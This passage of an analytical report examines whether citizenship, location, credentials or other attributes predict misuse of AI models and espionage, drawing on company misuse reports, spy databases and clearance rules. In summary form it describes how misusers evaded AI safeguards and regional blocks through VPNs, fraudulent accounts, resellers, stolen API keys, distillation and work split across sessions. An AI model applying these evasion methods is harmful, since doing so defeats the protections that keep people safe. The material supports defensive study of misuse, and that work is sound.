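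Anthropic reports no such correction for lateral movement, which it describes as one of the activities with the highest risk weight in its scoring. Some of the 9.6-point gap therefore comes from how it built the score. It is still reasonable to think that someone working inside a victim's network is more dangerous than someone writing malware that may never be used. To test this, Anthropic would need an outcome measured separately from the score, such as confirmed damage to victims.

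### Where the misusers were

The study ranks accounts by skill and activity, and its findings don't cover citizenship or location. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes where users were. It covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Type of activity | Where Anthropic places the users | Who they appeared to be |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Russia and China; others known mainly by language, such as French or Russian | Suspected state spies, students, criminals, a lone activist |
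| Influence operations | Russia, Iran, Turkey, France, Bangladesh, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates; also an Iranian exile group | Officials, state media staff, advertising firms, individuals |
| Surveillance | China, Iran and Mali; also a firm described as Israeli-Singaporean | Police and security bodies, contractors, a consultant |
| Conventional weapons | China, Russia and Yemen | Defence researchers, engineers, freelancers, a purchasing manager |
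| Biology | Countries withheld | Working scientists |
| Fraud | China | An app studio |
| Distillation | China | Seven AI laboratories |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and warns that they are not typical. The table therefore shows that misuse comes from many countries, but not how often it comes from each.

Influence operations are the hardest kind of misuse for a nationality test to catch. Five of the nine came from France, Turkey, Bangladesh, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. A test that refused only citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would have admitted all five, assuming the operators were local citizens. The French operation was an advertising agency that ran about 70 fake local news sites and changed its politics to suit its clients. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 accounts to produce fake news for rural voters.

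The records seem to support a narrow test based on the country of a user's organisation more strongly in the weapons and distillation cases than in the scam or propaganda cases. All six weapons cases came from China, Russia or Yemen, and all seven distillation campaigns came from Chinese companies. A state or company that wants a rival model has an obvious motive for this kind of diversion.

Even a user's precise location can mislead. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station. A location check would have placed the user in Africa, but Anthropic linked the work to an influence organisation under Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also banned a user in Mali, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards.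 The customer was Mali's intelligence service, so the relevant tie was to a domestic client.

OpenAI's cases are similarly spread across countries. Four of the ten cases in the June 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* probably originated in China, and others came from Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran. The October 2025 edition reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and describes scams that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

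One campaign can also involve several countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The users were probably in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with further activity in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan wrote in English and was connected to a for-hire group, while most of the others wrote in Russian.

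These reports often identify a user's language or probable location, but seldom their citizenship. In one of the June 2025 cases, people used ChatGPT to apply for remote technical jobs under false identities. Their methods matched those of schemes linked to North Korea, but OpenAI could not determine their location or nationality. Some may have been contractors. The schemes also sought people in the United States to receive company laptops and keep them running, and a nationality check would not have flagged any who were American citizens.

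### Where location is itself the offence

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI does not allow access from China or North Korea. Using either company's service from a place it excludes breaks its rules, whatever the user asks. Anthropic's ban records therefore include people whose only known offence was their location, so location will look like a strong predictor of being banned.

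Suppose a company serves country A and bars country B, and 10,000 people in each use its model. Ten people in each country are misusers, and the company catches half of them from their requests. It also detects and bans one in five users in B for being there. The company then bans 5 accounts from A and about 2,000 from B. The ban list alone would make users in B look about 400 times as dangerous, although the two countries have the same rate of misuse. A study of whether location predicts misuse would have to count only bans for harmful activity.

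That correction would still leave some bias. Anthropic says that when an account shows signs of operating from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity and ban those who fail. Investigators therefore look harder at users who seem to be in barred countries, and so find more misuse among them. Press's example of police who keep breathalysing people named Patrick involves the same bias.

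Blocking a country also changes who uses the service there. Many harmless people give up when a service refuses them, while a state-funded team will usually find a way in. Evading a block could therefore be a warning sign, because misusers would be more common among those who persist than among the country's users as a whole. But plenty of harmless people persist too. Anthropic found one reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced one of its biology cases to a single customer of that reseller.

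The regional blocks did not keep determined groups out. Users hid their locations with virtual private networks, registered with foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts, or bought access through resellers. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a location test would have counted those as users in friendly countries.

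Anthropic recognised the distillation campaigns by their scale and the kind of requests they sent. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. Three Iranian propaganda units hid their location but revealed who they were by repeatedly naming their institutions and roles in conversation.

Even when blocks fail, evaders have to pay resellers, replace banned accounts and risk losing their work. But Anthropic's evidence suggests that the model's safeguards did more than the blocks. Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable but gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

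### When the account holder is not the misuser

An identity check relies on the person who passed it being the person using the model. Criminals can get around the check by stealing an API key, a secret code that lets a company's software use the model and bills the company for it. In one case, criminals broke into an organisation that was a genuine customer, stole its key, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

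A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on keys stolen from customers. The activist mixed the attack traffic with the customers' own traffic and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Even the most careful check on those customers would have found nothing, because they had done nothing wrong.

Stolen keys also make ban records less reliable. Unless investigators identify the thief, the misuse appears under the customer's country, employer and payment history. If a company used these records to work out which attributes predict misuse, its results would partly reflect whose keys were easy to steal.

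Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One user, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of an individual to what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model. The user had not tried to access Claude, and the request reached it through one of thousands of accounts with false identities.

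Account history can also make a dangerous group look harmless. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team, probably freelancers in Russia, who were building software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. A company that examined each account separately would have had good reason to approve those eight.

Linking accounts solves that problem but can create false positives. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the team and does not say whether every member worked on the drones. If some did only civilian work, a ban on the whole group would have shut them out because of their colleagues. This is harder to judge when people share a login or one person uses several.

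Looking at single requests has the same weakness as looking at single accounts. The weapons engineers in Yemen divided their work across sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. Safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. A Russia-based purchasing manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists, and any of these requests could have come from an ordinary office. Only the whole series showed an attempt to get around European trade controls.

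These cases all support checks during use as well as at sign-up, but they don't show how accurate such checks are. Anthropic can describe only the groups it eventually connected, not those it missed, and it cannot count the ordinary freelancers whose work happened to resemble one piece of a weapons project.

### Biologists with real jobs

A credential test would have the most difficulty screening out the users in the biology cases, because they appear to have been working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It calls the cases examples of use that could support biological weapons development, so they are closer to suspected than proven misuse.

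The clearest warning came from a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project aimed to make the virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and investigators then noticed that the applicants seemed to be civilian researchers but planned to do the work at a military institute. Neither the topic nor the institution alone was enough to establish misuse, since such research can also help develop vaccines, but together they justified a closer look.

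The investigation found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions Anthropic does not serve. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and later adapted the platform to send biology questions to models with fewer restrictions. The case gives some support for using contextual signals, because knowing the institution involved helped investigators interpret the request. Banning an identity worked only until the operator registered another.

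In another case, a researcher with a credible institutional background spent weeks planning work on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. A KYC check might have confirmed the researcher's job, and so their ability to do the work, but it would not have revealed what they or their institution wanted from it. Anthropic's classifiers confined the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help those models gave was clerical.

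The remaining three cases show the limits of that protection. A customer of the reseller with more than a dozen users had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Two other researchers, supported by state programmes, used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to describe the materials vaguely in progress reports. The classifier mostly did not intervene, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons.

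Stated intent is also a poor test of misuse. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated users, because more capable ones know how to make their work look beneficial. Some users may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research and could have honestly said so while contributing to a weapons programme.

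Anthropic concluded that filters alone could not separate these uses and that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only through trusted access programmes. That conclusion supports the vetting rules that companies have since adopted, but the cases are limited evidence for it because they show filters failing to establish intent and include no example of a vetting programme succeeding.

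The most useful evidence in Anthropic's record comes from a search based on a user attribute, institutional affiliation. Its staff reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the results could be used for both harm and good.

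The search started from everyone with the attribute, so it included harmless people as well as suspicious ones, which the ban records rarely do. Even a tie to a particular state institution, a much narrower attribute than citizenship, mostly identified people doing ordinary science, so refusing everyone with that tie would have blocked more harmless people than suspicious ones. Work with dual-use potential is not always misuse, so the share of actual misusers would have been even smaller.

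However, the count is of research efforts, so it doesn't show how many people were involved. It also covers only work that reached Claude and that Anthropic could link to an institution. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require the same search of other institutions, including American and European universities, whose biologists also do dual-use work. If a quarter of the efforts at both kinds of institution had dual-use potential, a tie to a state institution wouldn't help predict which efforts had it. If the share were one in four at the state institutions and one in a hundred at the others, the tie would be a strong reason to examine someone further.

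### What led investigators to each case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company finds suspicious activity: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

| Case | Company | What first drew attention, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on chikungunya | Anthropic | A classifier blocked the request |
| Russian-run radio propaganda in central Africa | Anthropic | A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation |
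| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | A tip from OpenAI |
| Malware hidden in a gaming tool | OpenAI | Automated detection of cyber abuse |
| Posts on both sides of American political debates | OpenAI | A tip from Meta |
| Articles placed on African news sites | OpenAI | A tip from Meta |

Investigators usually inferred users' countries from clues, and none of these investigations began with a user's citizenship. In a case from early 2026, OpenAI attributed a group of accounts to mainland China because the users wrote in Simplified Chinese, worked mainly during Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs, while claiming to belong to a Hong Kong company. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators also relied on police terminology and on work reports that users had uploaded.

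Such clues help a company attribute an operation it has already found, but they would be much weaker for choosing suspects. Hundreds of millions of harmless people write in Chinese, and many people use VPNs for privacy or to reach their office network.

How companies find misuse also affects which countries appear in their records. Companies compare new accounts with infrastructure and methods that security firms have already linked to known groups, and the best-known state groups come from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the June 2025 cases, for example, OpenAI identified accounts using infrastructure related to two hacking groups that others had publicly attributed to China. A new group from a country that few investigators watch would be easier to miss.

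Both companies increasingly judge patterns of activity. OpenAI says it looks for patterns across a user's conduct because a meaningful share of the threats it sees involve requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as translating text, changing code or building a website. The malware developer in the June 2025 cases opened a new account for each small improvement to the code, but OpenAI's detection system still found the activity.

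The content of a single conversation can be misleading. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. Both groups may paste in the same fraudulent message. If a filter flagged every conversation that contained one, up to three quarters of the flagged conversations could come from people trying to protect themselves. The useful signal would be what the person wanted done with the message.

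### Attackers at home

Company reports concentrate on networks because investigators can follow the links between a group's accounts. A person who asks a few questions from one ordinary account is much harder to find. Two attacks in the United States in 2025 illustrate this kind of use.

On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Livelsberger died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Six days later, Las Vegas sheriff Kevin McMahill announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to look up explosives. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT's answers contained information already available on the internet and warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

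On 17 May, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old from California, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The blast killed him and injured four other people. A federal criminal complaint against an alleged supplier of the explosive materials cites records showing that Bartkus had researched explosives with an AI chat application.

Both men were Americans living in the United States, so they would have passed any nationality or location test. Livelsberger would probably have passed a credential test too. The Army requires Special Forces soldiers to be citizens and to qualify for a security clearance, and a soldier with that training could give a plausible professional reason for asking about explosives.

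These two cases prove that domestic attackers exist but cannot establish how common they are. Both came to light because police examined the attacker's records after an attack. The same method would not uncover people who asked similar questions and did nothing, or foreign users planning attacks elsewhere. It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped, since both men might have found what they needed through an ordinary search.

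A company's only warning before either attack would have come from the user's requests or from what else it knew about the user. Miners, chemistry students and novelists may also ask about explosives, and their questions would greatly outnumber those of bombers. A company that refuses dangerous details to everyone doesn't have to tell these people apart, but miners then have to look elsewhere.

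## What databases of convicted spies show

Databases of convicted spies contain attributes that AI companies seldom see, because prosecutors and reporters uncover a suspect's birthplace, relatives, debts and friendships after an arrest. AI companies often have to guess where a banned user lives, and they rarely learn the user's citizenship. Most of the spies were insiders or worked through one, so their records concern diversion and are more useful for deciding who should handle a model's weights than which customers to trust.

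### The Defense Department's 209 Americans

In 1986 the US Defense Department founded a research centre on personnel security, prompted by the case of John Walker, a Navy radio operator who had spied for 20 years. The centre keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in it, who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Coders compiled the data from press reports, court papers and books. Most of the 209 had criminal convictions. The rest had defected, died or received immunity before a verdict, and the centre included them because the evidence against them was clear.

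Herbig split the group by the date each person began spying: 68 before 1980, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 from 1990 onwards. The last group is the most relevant today.

| Attribute | People who began spying in 1990–2015 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 61 of 67 | 91% |
| Born in the United States | 44 of 67 | 66% |
| Naturalised citizen | 23 of 67 | 34% |
| Relatives abroad | 31 of 67 | 46% |
| Foreign business contacts or acquaintances | 39 of 67 | 58% |
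| No security clearance at the start | 29 of 67 | 43% |
| Volunteered rather than being recruited | 39 of 66 | 59% |

All of these people were Americans because the centre's database includes only Americans. A rule granting access to every US citizen would have admitted all of them, except any who naturalised after they began spying. But the database can't show whether citizens are more or less risky than foreigners, because it includes no foreigners.

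At least 37 of the 67 held a clearance when they began, so they had already passed the government's vetting. The 29 without one often didn't need it. Across all three periods, 62 people had no clearance, and 21 of them worked with an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers worked in a bookshop and a bank. For 30 years, her husband Kendall, a State Department analyst, memorised secrets or took notes at work, and she transcribed them for Cuba. Similarly, an AI company that vetted only the account holder would not have vetted a spouse who used the account at home.

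The high share of volunteers also limits what screening can find before granting access. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the 67 spies, and friends or relatives recruited 11. Many volunteers approached a foreign embassy themselves, so a background check the month before would have found no contact with a foreign service.

### What moved them

Of the 67 recent spies in Herbig's data, 37 (55%) acted at least partly for money and 30 (45%) at least partly from divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States. Money was the main motive for 25 of them and divided loyalties for 24. Herbig's findings are usually summarized as 28% for money and 22% for divided loyalties, but those are shares of the 134 motives that coders recorded, since many of the spies had more than one.

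Money led by a much wider margin in the 1980s, when it was the main motive for 47 of 74 people and divided loyalties were the main motive for 13. Access screening based on the spies of the 1980s would have looked for debts and been less suited to later spies.

Coercion is the danger behind the best argument for a nationality test, but it played some part for only two of the 67 recent spies and was nobody's main motive after 1979. Yet 22 of the 23 naturalised spies had relatives abroad, so they could often have been pressured. This weakens the argument as it applies to naturalised Americans, but not necessarily as it applies to foreign citizens, who are missing from the data and may be easier to threaten. The evidence about motives also comes partly from what spies said after their arrest. Defendants have good reason to mention a threat, unless the people making it can still reach their families.

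### Naturalised citizens and foreign ties

Naturalised citizens made up 34% of the recent spies, up from 16% in the 1980s, but only about 5% of all American citizens at the 2000 census. Dividing 34% by 5% gives a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is large enough to take seriously. A nationality test can't pick up this difference, because naturalised Americans count as citizens. A test based on country of birth could, but only by refusing a very large number of people who aren't spies. The database has 23 naturalised citizens who began spying over a 26-year period, fewer than one a year, from a population of roughly 12.5 million. Refusing every naturalised citizen would have shut out about 14 million people for each spy who began in a given year.

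Herbig also set divided loyalties and foreign ties against citizenship. For the 67 recent spies, the counts work out as follows.

| | Born in the US (44) | Naturalised (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Divided loyalties among their motives | 13 (30%) | 17 (74%) |
| Relatives abroad | 9 (20%) | 22 (96%) |
| Foreign business contacts or acquaintances | 19 (43%) | 20 (87%) |
| Foreign cultural ties, such as speaking the language of origin at home | 14 (32%) | 20 (87%) |

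The 74% is the share of naturalised spies who had divided loyalties. It doesn't measure how common divided loyalties are among naturalised citizens, because the database leaves out people who stayed loyal.

Herbig concludes that the growth in divided loyalties should not be attributed to naturalised citizens alone. The counts partly support this. Among spies born in the United States, the share with divided loyalties rose from 16% in the 1980s to 30% after 1990. But the total number of spies with this motive rose from 18 to 30, and naturalised citizens accounted for nine of the additional 12.

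Of the 30 recent spies with divided loyalties, 13 were born in the United States, as were 19 of the 39 people with foreign business contacts or acquaintances. Checking for foreign ties would therefore identify some people who would be missed by checking only birthplace.

Fifty-eight per cent of recent spies had foreign contacts, which Herbig defines broadly enough to include an acquaintance. Nobody has collected the rate among comparable Americans, so we don't know how useful a check for such contacts would be. If a quarter of them have one, the likelihood ratio is 2.3. If half do, as might be true of engineers or importers, it is 1.2 and the check is nearly useless. The coders also put "no" and "unknown" in the same category, and reporters may have looked harder for family abroad when the defendant was an immigrant.

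A foreign tie may also go undetected. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a defence contractor in Hawaii, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student in 2011 and gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he reported this one but changed her name to a man's.

### Why refusing men would not work

Being male is the most common attribute in the first table. A rule denying access to men would have stopped 61 of the 67 recent spies, far more than any rule based on birthplace or foreign ties. Nobody proposes such a rule, because almost all the men it excluded would never have spied.

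Men are about half the population, so the likelihood ratio for being male is at most 1.9. Even that overstates how well being male predicts spying, because men hold four times as many of the government and military jobs that give access to secrets as women do, according to Herbig. If 80% of the people with the opportunity to spy are men and 91% of spies are men, the likelihood ratio is 1.1.

Suppose that 80% of the million applicants in the earlier example were men, and that 91 of the 100 misusers were. Refusing all men would stop 91 misusers and turn away about 800,000 harmless people, or 8,800 for each misuser stopped. Refusing people at random would turn away about 10,000 for each, so knowing applicants' sex would barely help the company identify misusers.

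### Passports and loyalties that pointed different ways

Ana Montes was born an American citizen to a Puerto Rican family. In 1984, while she was a part-time graduate student in Washington, she was recruited by Marta Velazquez, who already worked for Cuban intelligence. The following March the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports. Their training there included practice polygraph tests, the countermeasure that worried the National Research Council. Montes later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and she reported to Havana for 17 years until her arrest in September 2001.

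She had neither Cuban citizenship nor Cuban ancestry. Her links to the country were a strong belief about American policy and a trip she had hidden. At her sentencing she said she felt "morally obligated to help the island defend itself". She would have passed a nationality test, and probably a check on foreign relatives too.

Ben-Ami Kadish's case is a different kind of mismatch. He was born in Connecticut, grew up in British Palestine from the age of four and fought for Israel's independence. From 1963 he worked as an engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey. Between 1979 and 1985 he took home about 150 classified documents for an Israeli official to photograph in Kadish's basement. The FBI arrested him in 2008, when he was in his eighties. He pleaded guilty, paid a $50,000 fine and served no time in prison.

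Kadish was a US citizen by birth, so a test based on citizenship or birthplace would not have flagged him. A check on foreign ties would have revealed a great deal, but only if it included friendly countries. His ties were to Israel, a friend of the United States.

The people in Tai Shen Kuo's case differed on each attribute. Kuo came from Taiwan on a tennis scholarship, became a US citizen and ran an import business with an office in Beijing. He passed American military information to a Chinese handler. One of his sources, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, thought the information was going to Taiwan. Another, James Fondren, was a retired Air Force officer who wrote paid "opinion papers" for Kuo's contact and kept writing them after he returned to a government job. Kuo's courier, Yu Xin Kang, was a Chinese intelligence officer and a permanent resident of the United States.

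Kuo was born in Taiwan, but his business ties were to China, the country he spied for. Bergersen's only relevant tie was his friendship with Kuo. Kang, the only foreign citizen in the group, is not in the Defense Department's database, which covers only Americans. The June 2026 order would not have applied to her either, because she was a permanent resident and the order does not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

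### Counting spies of every origin

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) uses a database that includes both US-born and foreign-born spies, so the two groups can be compared. Nowrasteh built it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It covers 1990 to 2019 and lists 1,485 people who spied on the US government or on private organisations while on American soil. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin.

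Nowrasteh's database includes people awaiting trial and people on the run as well as convicted spies. Nowrasteh also included doubtful cases, preferring to overcount rather than undercount. The database records country of birth, not citizenship, so a naturalised American counts as foreign-born.

Nowrasteh estimates that a foreign-born person had a 1 in 2.2 million chance per year of committing espionage and being identified, compared with 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born person. By these estimates, foreign-born people were 5.8 times as likely to be identified as spies.

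The 890 cases over 30 years average about 30 a year, so a rate of 1 in 2.2 million implies a population of about 66 million. The foreign-born population of the United States was much smaller, at about 20 million in 1990 and 45 million in 2019. Nowrasteh's population is larger because it adds each year's arrivals on temporary visas to the residents. A tourist who stays for a week therefore counts as much as an immigrant who stays all year, and someone who enters three times may count three times.

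Tourists have little chance to steal secrets, so including them in the denominator makes foreign-born people look safer. If the denominator includes only foreign-born residents, who averaged about 34 million over the period, the foreign-born rate rises to about 1 in 1.1 million, which is 11 times the native-born rate instead of 6. Some of the spies were visitors, so the true ratio is probably between 6 and 11.

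In Nowrasteh's count, foreign-born people were 60% of spies and 21% of the population, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. If only residents are counted, they were 12% of the population and the ratio is about 5. Foreign birth is therefore about as informative as attribute A in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 4.

### Arms dealers in the count

More than half of Nowrasteh's cases, 815 of the 1,485, involved violations of the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts sending weapons and some information about them abroad. Many of these people were not spies in the usual sense. In 281 cases the goods went to people in Mexico, probably members of drug cartels or other criminal groups. Nowrasteh kept all the arms export cases in the main count to avoid choosing among them, but also published the figures without them.

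| | All cases | Without arms-export cases |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born offenders | 890 | 374 |
| Native-born offenders | 583 | 296 |
| Annual rate, foreign-born | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Annual rate, native-born | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 in 25.8 million |
| Likelihood ratio of foreign birth | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Removing the arms cases hardly changes the likelihood ratio but more than halves the rate of identified offenders. A rule that refused every foreign-born person would turn away about 2.2 million harmless people a year for each identified offender, or 5.3 million if arms dealing doesn't count as spying. It would also miss the 44% of spies, excluding arms cases, who were born in the United States.

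Some of the arms-export cases were serious, and in some of them nationality was part of the offence. John Reece Roth, an American-born professor at the University of Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work on drone research for the US Air Force, though the contract barred foreign nationals. He was sentenced to four years. That part of his conduct would have been legal if the students had been American. Cases like this link foreigners to espionage by definition, much as a regional block makes anyone who uses a service from a barred country a rule-breaker.

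### A test limited to a few countries

Nowrasteh's figures can also be used to roughly try out a test limited to a few named states. The table leaves out the arms-export cases, and its population figures are back-calculated from the published rates.

| Born in | Share of identified spies | Likelihood ratio | Harmless people refused per spy, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any foreign country | 56% | 2.7 | 5.3 million |
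| China | 18% | 23 | 614,000 |
| China, Iran or Russia | 30% | 28 | 509,000 |

Narrowing the test makes it about ten times as informative, but it also misses more spies. 70% of the spies were born outside the places it flags, mostly in the United States.

Nobody has shown that AI misusers resemble these spies. If they did, the three-country test would stop 30 of the 100 misusers in the earlier example of a million applicants and refuse about 10,600 harmless people, or about 350 for each misuser stopped. That is far better than attribute A, which refused 2,500 for each one stopped, but far worse than signal B, the suspicious pattern in an account's history, which stopped 50 misusers and refused about 20 harmless people for each.

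The figure of 28 is high partly because many of the Iranian cases were breaches of the American embargo on Iran, which people with Iranian family or business are much more likely to commit. Because the test uses birthplace, it also excludes people who left China as children and have been American citizens for decades. Ancestry alone did not predict spying. Americans of Chinese descent who were born in the United States made up 1.1% of the population in Nowrasteh's comparison and 0.9% of native-born spies.

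Foreign governments also do not rely only on their own people. Of the 276 people whom Nowrasteh lists as spying for China's benefit, 65 were born in the United States and 99 were not ethnically Chinese. These numbers may be too low, because Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies were working for their country of birth when their purpose was unclear.

### Only the people who were caught

Both databases leave out spies who were never caught. Herbig says there are undoubtedly cases that remain secret or undiscovered, and Nowrasteh discusses over several pages how identified spies may differ from unidentified ones.

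The effect on the likelihood ratio can be large. If investigators are twice as likely to catch a foreign-born spy as a native-born one, perhaps because they watch foreign-born people more closely, the true ratio of spying rates would be 2.9, half the observed 5.8. If they are 5.8 times as likely, the two groups would spy at the same rate. Prosecutors may also charge people on thinner evidence because of their origins, which would inflate the observed ratio too.

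The number of spies caught may depend partly on how hard American agencies look for them. Nowrasteh counts 17 China-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. China's government spied more in the later period, but American agencies also looked harder, and we can't tell from the counts alone how much each contributed to the increase. Spies for friendly governments are probably undercounted. Nowrasteh points out that American authorities rarely prosecuted Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, although the U.S. government considered it significant.

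Selection could also make the databases understate the foreign share, if the best spies are disproportionately foreign. A trained officer of a foreign service should be harder to catch than an engineer who copies files to start a business. Nowrasteh suspects that amateurs make up much of China's total because they make mistakes and get caught.

The database also misses spies who had not been caught when it closed in 2015. Herbig found it heartening that spies' careers were getting shorter. Of those who began before 1980, 37% lasted at least five years, compared with only 18% of those who began after 1990. Part of this decline is probably due to the cutoff. Someone who began in 1975 and spied for 20 years had plenty of time to be found before 2015, while someone who began in 2010 and meant to continue for 20 years would still have been at work and missing from the count. Cases can take decades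 to become public. Cuba recruited Velazquez in 1983, and the public learned of it in 2013.

### Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, the best-known theft of AI secrets to reach a courtroom, shows how much depends on which cases a database includes. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company, founded another, and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

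In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government links. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

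Ding's theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

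Ding would not count under Herbig's rules because he is not American. He would count under Nowrasteh's rules whether or not the espionage verdict had survived, because stealing trade secrets is enough. A database of economic espionage would have included him in February and dropped him in September, although his conduct was the same.

A nationality test would have kept Ding away from Google's files, so the case is some evidence for such a test. But it is only one case, and nobody has compared it with the Chinese engineers at American AI companies who took nothing. Ding's behaviour was a more specific warning, because few harmless engineers copy hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while setting up a company in the same field.

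That warning would also have worked on Chenguang Gong, whom a rule admitting all US citizens would have let in. Gong, an engineer in Southern California and a citizen of both the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research laboratory. They included trade secrets about sensors that detect missile launches, according to the Justice Department. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received 46 months in prison, almost four times Ding's sentence.

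## What security clearances and pathogen approvals show

Gong passed the citizenship test, as did all 209 people in Herbig's database, so a government that wants to protect secrets has to screen its own citizens too. The US security clearance system does this on the largest scale. In October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets the rules for clearances.

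With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. The government then evaluates eligible applicants on their debts, drug use, honesty, foreign ties and many other factors.

### Thirteen guidelines and one judgement

An applicant fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check it against records and interviews. An adjudicator then compares the findings with the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which apply to every federal agency. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems.

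Each guideline describes a concern, then lists facts that may disqualify someone and facts that may mitigate the concern. Unpaid debts, for example, count against an applicant because someone short of money has more reason to get it illegally. They count for less if they resulted from job loss or illness and the applicant has acted responsibly and is now repaying them. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, since it may come from spying.

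The adjudicator then judges the whole person, considering how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether anyone could use it for blackmail, and whether it is likely to happen again. Two people with the same debt can therefore get different decisions. If the adjudicator is still unsure, "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security", so the applicant is denied clearance. The rule accepts more false positives to miss fewer offenders.

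### How relatives and passports count

Suppose Lena Haddad, who was born in Jordan and became a US citizen at 30, applies for a security clearance. Her sister teaches in Amman.

Under the foreign influence guideline for security clearances, an applicant's sister abroad is a concern only if their contact creates a heightened risk of pressure, inducement or exploitation. The adjudicator looks at her country, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets or has a terrorism problem. A sister who teaches in Amman would worry the government less than a brother who works in a foreign ministry.

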